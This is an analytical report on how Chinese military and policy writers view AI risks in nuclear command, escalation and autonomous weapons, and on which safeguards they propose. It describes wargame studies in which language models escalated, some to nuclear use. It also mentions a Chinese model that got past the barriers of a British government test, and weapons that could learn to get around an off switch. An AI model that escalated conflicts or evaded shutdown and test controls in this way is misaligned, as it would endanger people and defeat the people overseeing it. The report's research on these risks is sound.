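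The sceptics have the stronger technical argument for now. But leaders act on what they believe about their forces, and a Chinese leader who wrongly thought the Americans could find every launcher would feel the same pressure to fire.

### AI in China's own nuclear command

Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It traditionally planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, so a false alarm mattered little. The US Defense Department believes that China is now building satellites and ground radars that would let it launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive. If so, the accuracy of its warning system matters much more, because a false alarm could lead China to launch.

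Chinese experts think AI is suited to this because the sensors produce more data than people can check in the few minutes available. Software could screen the data, separate false alarms from real ones and give leaders more time to decide. Some authors also want AI to suggest possible responses to a nuclear or conventional attack.

Others doubt that the software would be reliable enough. Nobody has a large record of real nuclear attacks for an AI to learn from, and one Chinese observer warned that scarce data would make its results unreliable. An enemy could also deceive it by working out which signs it relies on, then hiding some and faking others. Deepfakes of political or military leaders could mislead the intelligence officers who advise on a response. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, a research institute linked to the foreign ministry, argued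 that putting AI into nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz points out that a future officer might trust an AI too much to do the same. If the AI has correctly filtered out hundreds of false alarms, the officer will have little reason to doubt it when it gets one wrong.

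China keeps secret how much of this it has done. China Brief found that Beijing was open about its general ambitions for military AI but secretive about any plans for its nuclear forces.

### What Xi and Biden agreed, and what followed

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't binding and covers only the final decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that the harder problem is everything that leads up to that decision. Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven for analysing drone video, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems. Many other sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information into them.

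A leader could therefore follow the statement exactly and still start a war because of an AI's mistake. For example, image-recognition software might wrongly report that launchers have left their bases, and a language model might then include the report in an intelligence summary without mentioning its source. The leader and any advisers reading the summary may not know that it depends on AI. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, but considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

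The two governments returned to the subject in 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired that February without a successor. It suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone.

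Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the accounts that China and the United States published after Xi visited Washington in September. China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could continue to discuss its risks and benefits. The United States was more specific, announcing a dialogue that would next meet by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan sees these as confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misunderstandings, because they include no means of enforcement or verification.

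Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks, which are the American version of the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

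Bessent first described the limit as human involvement in "any military decisions", but then said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is narrower, and most of the paths that Chinese authors fear begin with something small. A drone jamming another drone is hardly a major operation, so under the second version nobody would have to approve the first 20 moves of an escalating exchange. The incident channel might help more at that stage, if China answers it.

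### Language models as wartime leaders

Researchers have also tested whether an AI that advised or replaced leaders would escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. Rong and Hu were probably thinking of this experiment when they wrote of language models suddenly launching nuclear attacks.

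In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 days. Every day each leader could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model summarized the results. The simulations began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that was not trained on human ratings.

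All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when they started at peace. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some models' stated reasons for attacking were deterrence and the advantage of striking first.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, suspected that careless use of the models explained much of this. They repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral, which had little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37 with the original settings and 3.33 when they made its answers less random. When they asked it to think about ways to calm the situation before acting, the score was 2.76, 57 per cent below the original, and the nuclear strikes stopped.

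A few dozen words of instruction thus made a large difference. That is encouraging if the user wants peace, but an officer could presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and a headquarters might drop the instruction if it thought restraint was losing the war.

Newer models were no more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

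| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a lesser move it had chosen. Payne included such accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorized acts. The player whose move was escalated knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the attack, a situation similar to the misreadings Chinese authors fear.

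Two other results are relevant to these fears. No model made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the available actions involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that contained them, but the result suggests that testing an adviser without time pressure may reveal little about the advice it would give with minutes left.

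It is less clear what these results mean for China, because none of the three experiments used a Chinese model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also points out that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether a different language could make a model more restrained. A PLA headquarters would presumably use a Chinese model, prompt it in Chinese and train it further on PLA doctrine, including the idea that measured escalation can be useful.

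### Could fear of AI make states more careful?

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that armies will behave foolishly. Armies want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis. If officers know that an algorithm may fail, they have a strong reason to keep it away from nuclear weapons. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. If he is right, the articles Bresnick collected are reassuring, because people who fear AI's errors are more likely to guard against them.

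Horowitz expects the danger to change as a technology matures. It is greatest at first, when people trust the technology too much and stop looking for errors. After some failures they trust it too little, and finally their expectations match what it can do. PLA Daily's more enthusiastic writers seem to be in the first stage. The scholars who worry about escalation are already past it, so the outcome depends partly on which group advises the people who buy and use the systems.

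Horowitz also argues that a country confident in its ability to retaliate has less need to take risks with AI. China's growing arsenal should make it more confident, but its experts still worry about American sensors and their own submarines. Launch on warning also makes fast software more attractive. Horowitz adds that autocracies may like AI because it lets a few loyal people control large forces from the centre, and expects this to appeal particularly to Leninist states such as China.

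### Warnings about someone else's AI

Many of the Chinese warnings are about American weapons. The analysts in China Brief's survey see American use of AI in nuclear command as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and cite American efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme by cyberattack as an example of what China might face. Writers who warn that American AI could start a war are not necessarily calling for the PLA to restrain its own AI.

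This doesn't make the arguments false. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, also listed autonomous weapons, surveillance, command networks and distorted decisions as ways AI could bring the two countries closer to war. The danger of a first strike also exists regardless of who is to blame for it. If American sensors make Chinese leaders fear for their missiles, those leaders might launch too early.

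Blaming the United States gives the PLA a reason to speed up, as does Rong and Hu's fear of a surprise attack. The analysts in China Brief's survey expected China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at getting through American defences.

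## How common are these worries, and how far can the texts be believed?

Chinese military writers often warn about AI on the theory pages of PLA Daily and in articles on strategy, but seldom in the engineering papers that make up much of the PLA's published AI research. Worries about an AI that people could not control at all are rare in all of these sources. None of the five main surveys of this literature counted the articles that warn of losing control, so it is hard to be more exact. The surveys covered different questions, and their results seem to conflict.

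### What the five surveys read

| Survey | Texts | How the researchers chose them | Result on lost control and escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from six outlets, October 2017 to December 2020 | Searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" | 11 articles raise ethical issues; none discusses how a first strike could escalate |
| CSET | 130 journal articles, 2020 to 2022, of which 59 received close study | Searched for AI together with words such as "deterrence" and "weapon" | Most of the scholars cited fear that AI could upset strategic stability |
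| Takagi | About 370 theory articles in PLA Daily, 2023, of which 132 mention military AI | Took every theory article of the year | "Many" articles warn of dangers such as runaway weapons and escalation, but there is no count |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 items, January 2024 to July 2025 | Read 16 journals and searched the press by keyword | Little on uncontrolled AI agency or escalation |
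| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | Searched the full text by keyword | Counts promises that a human commander decides, not warnings |

The oldest survey comes closest to showing how common these worries are. Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted 52 articles by theme and found that 34 discussed how people and machines would work together, while 11 raised ethical issues. These issues included weapons that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, operators who grow numb to killing, and doubt about who answers for a machine's actions, so the figure is only a rough guide to worries about control. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, 11 articles out of 52 would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 34 per cent. Some individual warnings were strong, though, and one writer said that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human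 race".

Sam Bresnick's study for CSET instead aimed to learn what Chinese experts thought was holding back military AI. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database of academic journals for titles and abstracts that mentioned AI or machine learning together with deterrence, nuclear weapons, strategic stability or weapons. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. The search produced 130 relevant articles, and Bresnick concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

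Both steps favoured worried authors. Scholars who write about AI and strategic stability usually do so because they think AI might upset it, and articles about obstacles naturally focus on problems. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the whole literature than it seems. If "most" meant 30 of the 59 articles, and none of the other 71 expressed the worry, it would appear in only 23 per cent of the 130 articles.

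Takagi avoided this problem by reading a full year of theory articles. Takagi counted the articles that recommended each use of AI: 40 discussed military decisions, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence how people think, and 10 awareness of the battlefield. There is no such count for the dangers, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means 20 of the 132 articles or 80. Takagi wanted to know whether the PLA was overlooking the weaknesses of AI. A few clear warnings were enough to show that it wasn't, but not to show how common such warnings are.

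### Why one survey found so little

Wang and colleagues' sample begins in January 2024, the month after Takagi's ends. Yet they found that PLA publications gave little attention to uncontrolled AI agency, escalation, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The most likely reason is that Wang and colleagues read a different kind of text. The 16 journals they used include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Communication Countermeasures*. Typical papers describe how to track ships in infrared images or predict when a bearing in navigation equipment will wear out. An engineer has little reason to discuss a crisis over Taiwan in such a paper. Wang and colleagues also had to rely on abstracts or summaries when they could not get the full text, and an abstract is likely to leave out a warning that takes up one paragraph of the conclusion.

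They also searched the press, but their reference list contains only about 20 articles from PLA Daily, whereas Takagi had 132 on military AI from a single year. The mix of sources alone could produce very different impressions. If one theory article in five warned of runaway weapons and no engineering paper did, Takagi would have found about 26 warnings. A sample of 20 theory articles and 80 engineering papers would contain only four, even if views within the PLA were the same in both cases.

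The surveys also use different terms. Takagi counts a drone that misbehaves because of a manufacturing flaw as a runaway weapon, but Wang and colleagues would probably not count it as uncontrolled AI agency. They did find worries about backdoors and other faults, including errors that users might overlook because no human would make them. Takagi and Wang's team therefore agree that PLA writers know AI can fail.

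The CSET study cites a Chinese concern that is closer to uncontrolled agency, that people may be unable to fully control AI systems and that this could endanger society. But it gives only two examples about controllability, compared with eight about the difficulty of explaining what an AI does. These are selected examples, so their numbers don't show how common each concern is, and most of the study's 59 articles came from outside the PLA.

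All the surveys use "escalation" in much the same way, so different definitions cannot explain their disagreement about it, but how the researchers sorted their material may explain part of it. For example, Wang and colleagues quote a PLA Daily article of September 2024 in which Shi Haiming and two co-authors argue that once a "hegemonic country" widely deploys autonomous weapons, it will have fewer reasons to hold back from intervening abroad, and the threshold for military action will fall. This is a warning about how wars start, but Wang and colleagues discuss it under the heading of adversaries who adopt AI.

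Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how first strikes could escalate, although some writers in their sample thought AI would make such strikes easier. One called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Others expected cheap robots to make war more likely. They were concerned about how wars begin but did not discuss how a small war might grow. Most of these articles came from PLA Daily, as all of Takagi's did, so the newspaper may have paid more attention to escalation by 2023. The 52 articles may also have been too few to include any discussion of it.

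Another explanation is that PLA writers have turned from speculation to practical use. Lim provides some support for this. The number of PLA Daily articles linking AI to training data or data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, far faster than the newspaper's AI coverage as a whole. Another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. The article on AI sycophancy that Liu reported in June 2026 fits this trend.

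However, writers who turn to practical matters do not necessarily worry less, but they seem to worry about different things. Some articles on data warn that skewed training could make a model direct fire at secondary targets, or that a narrow set of examples could produce a system with high test scores and low ability. No survey has applied one method to the same publications over the whole period, so we cannot say exactly how much of the conflict comes from timing. The difference between theory articles and engineering papers is large enough to explain most of the conflict.

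### Did the survey miss the article on AGI?

In an article on AGI, Rong and Hu asked whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves. PLA Daily published it on 21 January 2025. Wang and colleagues should have been able to find it, since they searched that newspaper and the date falls in the middle of the period they covered. Their reference list does not include it, but does include a PLA Daily article from two days later about using AI to assign targets to weapons.

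They may have read the article without citing it, since they reviewed one of their 16 journals without citing anything from it. Other foreign analysts noticed the subject at the time. The Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese military affairs, listed "PLA views on AGI and deterrence" among its topics for January, probably a reference to this article.

Including the article would hardly have changed the survey's result, because it would have been one item among more than 100 and only a few of its sentences concern control. It is still fair to conclude from the survey that the PLA has published little on the subject, but not that it has published nothing.

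### What Lim's numbers show

Lim selected about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control from everything PLA Daily published over eight and a half years. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles a year that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, or about seven a day. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 to 153, or about three a week.

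Between 2018 and 2025, the promises increased 3.4-fold and AI coverage 2.6-fold. If the promises had grown only as fast as the coverage, there would have been about 117 in 2025 instead of 153. Their share of AI articles rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent, a modest change from a low starting point. If 14 more articles in 2018 had contained such promises, the share would not have risen.

It is fairer to compare the promises with articles that discuss both AI and command, because an article about drones that deliver food has no reason to say who makes the final decision. Those articles roughly tripled in number, so the promise became only slightly more common among them, if at all. Lim's numbers show that PLA Daily has kept printing the promise as enthusiasm for AI has grown, but they are much weaker evidence that the newspaper is insisting on it more and more strongly.

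Keyword counts can also mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Lim's searches looked for combinations of phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", and no one sorted the articles by hand. Such a search could count an article that describes an American rule or predicts the end of human-in-the-loop control. It could also miss an author who argues for human command in unusual words. A single sentence at the end of an article counts as much as a full page of argument. Lim accepts that the numbers show how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way but do not replace a close reading.

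Most importantly, an author can promise that the commander will decide without believing that anything is likely to go wrong. Someone who wants thousands of autonomous drones, for example, can add the promise to reassure superiors. The 153 articles therefore show how often PLA Daily states the principle of human command, but not how many of its writers fear losing control.

### Do the writers mean it?

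Every article in PLA Daily needs official authorization. Lim therefore treats the repeated promise of human command as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity. An army can commit to a position that few of its officers believe, and it can keep them from publishing what they do believe.

Such a commitment still has some value. If a company offers the PLA software that issues orders without a commander's approval, an officer who objects can cite years of articles in the Central Military Commission's newspaper in support. The articles make the objection respectable, but no one has to accept it, and a commander who is losing a battle may ignore them.

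The promise is weak evidence of what an individual author believes, because party doctrine already requires something like it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that some writers refer directly to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. Suppose that half of all PLA writers worry about machines taking over command, and that 95 per cent of the worried writers and 90 per cent of the others include a sentence about human authority. Finding such a sentence in an article would raise the chance that its author is worried from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent.

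Officers also have a professional interest in claiming that software cannot replace them. Lim found that PLA Daily defends human command on operational grounds, such as battlefield needs, more than 20 times as often as it appeals to party control. But Lim adds that such arguments can also protect the standing of the officer corps. This motive would help explain why officers repeat the argument so often, though it does not make the argument wrong.

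Admissions of weakness are more convincing than statements of principle, especially when the author gains nothing by making them. In one article described in the CSET study, researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still records some military data on paper and seldom digitizes it, which Party doctrine does not require anyone to say. Engineers who describe a defect, however, often want money to fix it. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance says that Chinese sensors are far behind the best foreign ones, but this is less convincing because the vice chairman also asks the government to support the industry in the same article.

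Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so the CSET study also treats recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author says China should develop better underwater sensors, the study infers that the present ones are poor. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but it can lead readers to see complaints where none exist, because even an army with good sensors wants better ones.

Some warnings are also meant to embarrass the United States. In February 2025 Google loosened its restrictions on the military use of its AI. An official PLA social media account, Junzhengping Studio, responded that this could pose "immeasurable risks to the world" and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". The PLA gives up nothing by saying this, and it would benefit if American companies stopped working for the Pentagon. Shi and his co-authors' warning about a "hegemonic country"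 is similar, so neither text is good evidence that the PLA fears its own weapons.

This explanation works less well for technical articles. The CSET study points out that Chinese defence experts write these mainly for each other and are unlikely to mislead each other on purpose. A paper on why neural networks fail when they have too little training data is also unlikely to be an attempt to influence Washington. PLA Daily is harder to judge. Its articles on theory are written in Chinese for Chinese soldiers, but its editors know that foreign analysts read them.

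Wang and colleagues expect newspapers to be less frank than academic journals, because newspapers promote the party's positions and may leave out weaknesses that the party finds inconvenient. If so, PLA Daily should contain fewer warnings than the journals. However, Takagi found many there, which suggests that the party does not find general warnings about AI inconvenient. An author can say that autonomous weapons are dangerous without accusing anyone in the PLA of a mistake.

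### What the writers leave out

Censorship therefore probably affects some worries much more than others. An officer can write that drones may get out of control, but would find it much harder to write that a particular PLA drone did. The CSET study warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may withdraw whole publications. The issue of *PLA Watch* that mentioned AGI also reported new rules against information leaks, which would give officers another reason to avoid details. The lack of accidents in the published texts is almost no evidence of how many accidents the PLA has had.

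PLA Daily seems unable to discuss the risk that officers frightened by the purges might send in false reports and so corrupt the data that military AI depends on. Lim searched in several different ways and found no article that said this. The newspaper does cover related topics. More than 100 of its articles consider AI and data integrity together, and between 50 and 70 articles a year use terms for false or concealed reporting. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, after six times in all of 2025.

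Lim offers two explanations for this silence. The newspaper may be unable to print the connection because doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign, or the PLA may not have noticed it. Lim does not claim to know which is true, but the first seems much more likely. The newspaper's writers understand that bad data produce bad AI, and they know that some units send in false reports, so it would be surprising if none of them had made the connection.

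Rong and Hu wrote about uncontrollable AI in PLA Daily, and civilians have discussed it in other official publications, so the topic is not forbidden in the same way. Wang and colleagues say they cannot determine why PLA researchers write so little about it or the other neglected dangers, but they suggest several possible reasons. The researchers may not be interested, may not appreciate the risks, or may discuss them only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may think that safety specialists outside the military are the right people to study them.

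Lack of interest fits the evidence well. The journals concentrate on making weapons find, track and hit their targets, and engineers who are still trying to make drones navigate reliably have more urgent problems than superintelligence. Secrecy cannot be ruled out, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Papers in the CSET study openly discuss the risks of using AI in nuclear command and early warning, which are at least as sensitive. Secret journals are more likely to contain the details that open ones lack, such as test and wargame results.

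Military writers may also be leaving the subject to civilians. That would fit what they have published, but it would be a poor way to manage the risk, because China's internet regulator cannot tell the PLA how to supervise its weapons, and civilian researchers are unlikely to know which systems the PLA is building.

Wang and colleagues also found no PLA articles specifically about making AI politically reliable, even though civilian authorities had issued several rules on what content AI may produce. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses will be loyal to the party. Its engineers may likewise assume that a machine they have built will do what they intended. That would be more dangerous than keeping work on control secret, because an army can still solve a problem it studies in secret.

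## What safeguards do they propose?

Chinese defence experts mostly want to keep military AI under control through better engineering. They call for systems that explain their advice, tests of each part and then of the whole system, and technical standards shared by all suppliers. Their proposals for limiting what a weapon may do on its own are vaguer. Chinese diplomats have suggested a ban, but it would cover hardly any weapons that an army would want.

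### Systems that officers can trust

Bresnick's CSET study of articles from 2020 to 2022 gives the fullest account of the engineering remedies. Most of the experts who discussed AI's shortcomings doubted that anyone could yet use it responsibly and effectively in war. They called it "weak", suited to narrow tasks with clear limits, and unable to make value judgements or tell soldiers from civilians. Some of these complaints are out of date, because today's language models handle abstract ideas far better than the systems of 2022. The complaints about explanation and testing still apply.

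The experts worried that soldiers who distrust an AI system will use it badly or not at all, and that soldiers who rely on it too heavily may act on its errors and escalate a conflict unintentionally. At least one author explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, and another wanted to restrict its deployment.

Explainability is the proposed remedy for software whose reasoning nobody can follow. If a program labels a vehicle in a picture as a missile launcher, an explainable version would also mark the parts of the picture that led to the label. If it marks the long tube on the vehicle's back, an officer has some reason to agree. If it marks the mud under the wheels, the program has probably learned to associate launchers with mud in its training pictures, and the officer should ignore the label. But reading an explanation takes time, and a convincing one may not reflect how the program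 reached its answer.

Several proposals are meant to make up for the PLA's lack of combat data. One is transfer learning, in which a program already trained on millions of pictures of civilian trucks needs fewer pictures of military ones. Another is to give the program human knowledge in a form it can use, such as the weight of a launcher and the bridges that can carry it. Officers could check facts like these, unlike the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

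Some authors recommend guarding against hackers with "zero-trust" networks, in which even devices already inside the network have to prove their identity. Others suggest blockchain, a shared record that makes later tampering easy to spot. Neither would help if an adversary had poisoned the training data before the PLA collected it, and a blockchain would preserve the false labels.

### Testing the parts, then the whole

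The experts in the CSET study generally agreed that testing is essential, and some set out an order for it. Everyone involved, from component makers to network suppliers and the units that use the weapon, should test their own part before anyone links the parts. Developers should then test a drone by itself, and then as part of a swarm.

The last stage matters because parts that work separately can fail together. Suppose each drone moves away whenever another comes within 20 metres. This rule works in tests with one or two drones. But when 200 enter a narrow valley, each pushes its neighbours outward, and some may end up over a village the operators had told them to avoid.

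The same authors admitted that nobody can fully evaluate an autonomous weapon, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet. For example, if ten conditions matter, such as weather, light and jamming, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 9.8 million. At one test a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years, and the enemy could still do something the tests didn't cover.

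A good test record also doesn't rule out mistakes in combat. If a drone completes 1,000 varied trials without attacking a wrong target, its true error rate could still be about three in 1,000. An army that launched 2,000 such drones might make about six wrong attacks, even if the war resembled the trials.

Experts also complained that tests are expensive and can cause accidents, and that there is no agreed way to measure how intelligent a machine is. In response, they proposed better simulations, standard data sets for testing AI-guided missiles, and special test sites for unmanned equipment. Simulations would make millions of trials affordable, but they would include only the unexpected events that their designers thought of.

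### Standards that the PLA lacks

Testers also need to agree on what counts as a pass. Several authors wrote that the PLA's standards for AI were immature. Standardization of intelligent weapons was still at an early stage, and developers were building unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. One article described development under "scattered and chaotic conditions".

The experts wanted shared standards for algorithms, data, communications and testing, along with interchangeable parts, and some proposed new organizations to write the standards. Common standards could prevent some dangerous surprises. If one company's drones return home when they lose contact and another's keep attacking, an officer in charge of a mixed swarm can't predict what will happen when the enemy starts jamming.

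Their main reason was combat power, since the PLA expects the side with the better-connected forces to win. Some thought the United States had put off expanding its unmanned forces until its systems could work together. If the PLA did the same, poor standards would delay risky weapons. But common software also creates a safety risk, because a single flaw would affect every weapon that uses it. Bresnick's articles end in 2022, and the PLA may have improved its standards since then.

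### Stopping a machine and blaming a person

Writers in PLA Daily also propose procedures for commanders, who are supposed to make the final decision. Kong and colleagues want "safety valves" in every military agent, and Sun and Li want people to take back authority when a machine departs from the plan. Both safeguards require a working connection between the person and the machine.

The experts in the CSET study disagreed about how to deal with poor communications. Some wanted to make weapons more autonomous, which would solve a military problem but weaken a commander's ability to take over. Others wanted to improve communications, for example by passing messages from one underwater vehicle to the next or using radios that avoid jammed frequencies. This would help a commander take over.

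A shutdown mechanism also has to work on a system that looks for ways around obstacles. Chinese models now pose this problem as well as American ones. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test in August 2026. In May, China's internet regulator had issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and under which users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The guidelines are for civilian agents, but they cover intervention in more detail than the PLA essays do.

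China's diplomats have called for training and human responsibility too. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to UN talks in Geneva, would require people who develop and use such weapons to receive systematic training and follow the relevant laws. A Chinese position paper from 2021 asked governments to set up ways of holding people accountable and to ensure that humans always bear the final responsibility.

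The threat of punishment gives a commander a reason to check the machine's work, but it may be hard to decide whom to punish. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a funeral for a military convoy, the commander may have chosen a lawful area, the programmer may have followed the specification, and the testers may have found no fault. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that responsibility becomes much harder to assign when a weapon is highly autonomous and people remain only partly involved.

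### Is there a binding PLA rule?

The PLA has no known public rule on autonomy in weapons. It may have a secret one, because it does not publish its binding rules for operations. China is a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to review whether new weapons are legal, but Mako notes that China reveals very little about how it does this.

The United States has a public rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its current text dates from January 2023, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon still cited that version in February 2026.

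| Question | US directive | China's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The US Defense Department | Nobody, as it is a proposal to other governments |
| What must people be able to do? | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Keep control at all times and suspend the weapon at any moment |
| Who approves a weapon? | Senior officials, before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions | Each country decides |
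| What testing is necessary? | Realistic tests of hardware and software | The weapon must be reliable, but there is no test procedure |
| What if the weapon can't stay within its limits? | It must end the attack or ask its operator | People must be able to suspend it |

The American rule bans no type of weapon and does not require a person to approve each shot. The department can skip the senior review when it has an urgent military need, and it can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. China's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any moment is stricter, if read literally. But an American officer can point to a rule that a project has broken, and outsiders can ask whether the review took place, while nobody outside the PLA can do the same for a Chinese weapon.

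### What China would ban

China set out its general position in December 2021 at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported that China's ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper on military AI and opposed using the technology "to seek absolute military superiority". The paper asked countries to follow humanitarian law and ethical norms.

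The 2022 working paper was more specific. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which governments should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** It carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes in the task or controls it from beginning to end.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
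4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China proposed that governments consider a treaty against weapons with all five characteristics. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes almost the same list from 2018, when China used it to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. A weapon that lacked even one characteristic would not have counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. Since 2022 it would count, and China says governments should regulate it.

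The fifth characteristic is closer to the fear of an AI that people cannot control than most of what the PLA has published. Chinese diplomats described a machine that exceeds its makers' expectations years before PLA Daily published Rong and Hu's article on AGI. But the ban would not cover such a machine if it could tell military targets from civilian ones, or if its makers had given it an off switch. The definition does not address whether the machine might learn to get around the switch.

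### A loitering weapon with a recall function

A loitering weapon is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose the PLA had one that could search for air-defence radars for two hours and attack them without human approval. An officer could send a signal that makes it break off and fly back.

| Characteristic | Does the weapon have it? |
|---|---|
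| Lethality | Yes, because its warhead can kill the radar's crew |
| Autonomy | Probably not, because the officer can intervene, though nobody has to |
| Impossibility of termination | No, because of the recall signal |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, because it looks for radars |
| Evolution | No, because its software stays the same during the flight |

The weapon has one of the five characteristics, or two if nobody happens to intervene and that counts as autonomy. China's ban would not affect it. It also seems to meet the main condition for an acceptable weapon, that people can suspend it at any time.

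That condition does not require anyone to know what the weapon is about to hit. If the drone dives from 1,500 metres away at 50 metres a second, the officer has 30 seconds to recall it. Those seconds are useful if the drone has sent a picture showing a radar beside a hospital, but without a picture the officer has no reason to stop the attack.

If the enemy jams the recall signal, people can no longer suspend the weapon at any time, so it is no longer clearly acceptable. But it is not unacceptable either, because it still looks for radars and does not learn. The same is true if the manufacturer leaves out the recall function to save money. The weapon would have three of the five characteristics, and the working paper does not say what governments should do about it. China could close this gap by banning every weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones.

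### Does the definition ban almost nothing?

Mako argues that China's definition is remarkably narrow because a weapon must have all five characteristics at once, which leaves out many weapons China is developing. Using some of these could still violate humanitarian law, for example if they fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded place. Mako thinks China's position in practice allows weapons that people only supervise.

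A stronger criticism is that China would be giving up weapons it does not want and may not legally use. No sensible commander wants a weapon that attacks regardless of the target and that nobody can stop, since it might attack the commander's own troops. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

In the working paper, China replies that a wider ban would be too broad. It argues that a weapon that uses autonomy only to navigate or to watch for the enemy is not necessarily indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken a country's legitimate defence and even its peaceful use of the technology. China also warns that widening the talks would lead to more disagreement among governments and make the talks less likely to achieve anything. It wants to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people.

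The point about agreement is serious because the CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. A narrow ban can also have some effect. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising a laser that could damage soldiers' eyes. That year the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but allowed other military lasers. China joined that ban, and the working paper suggests it as a model.

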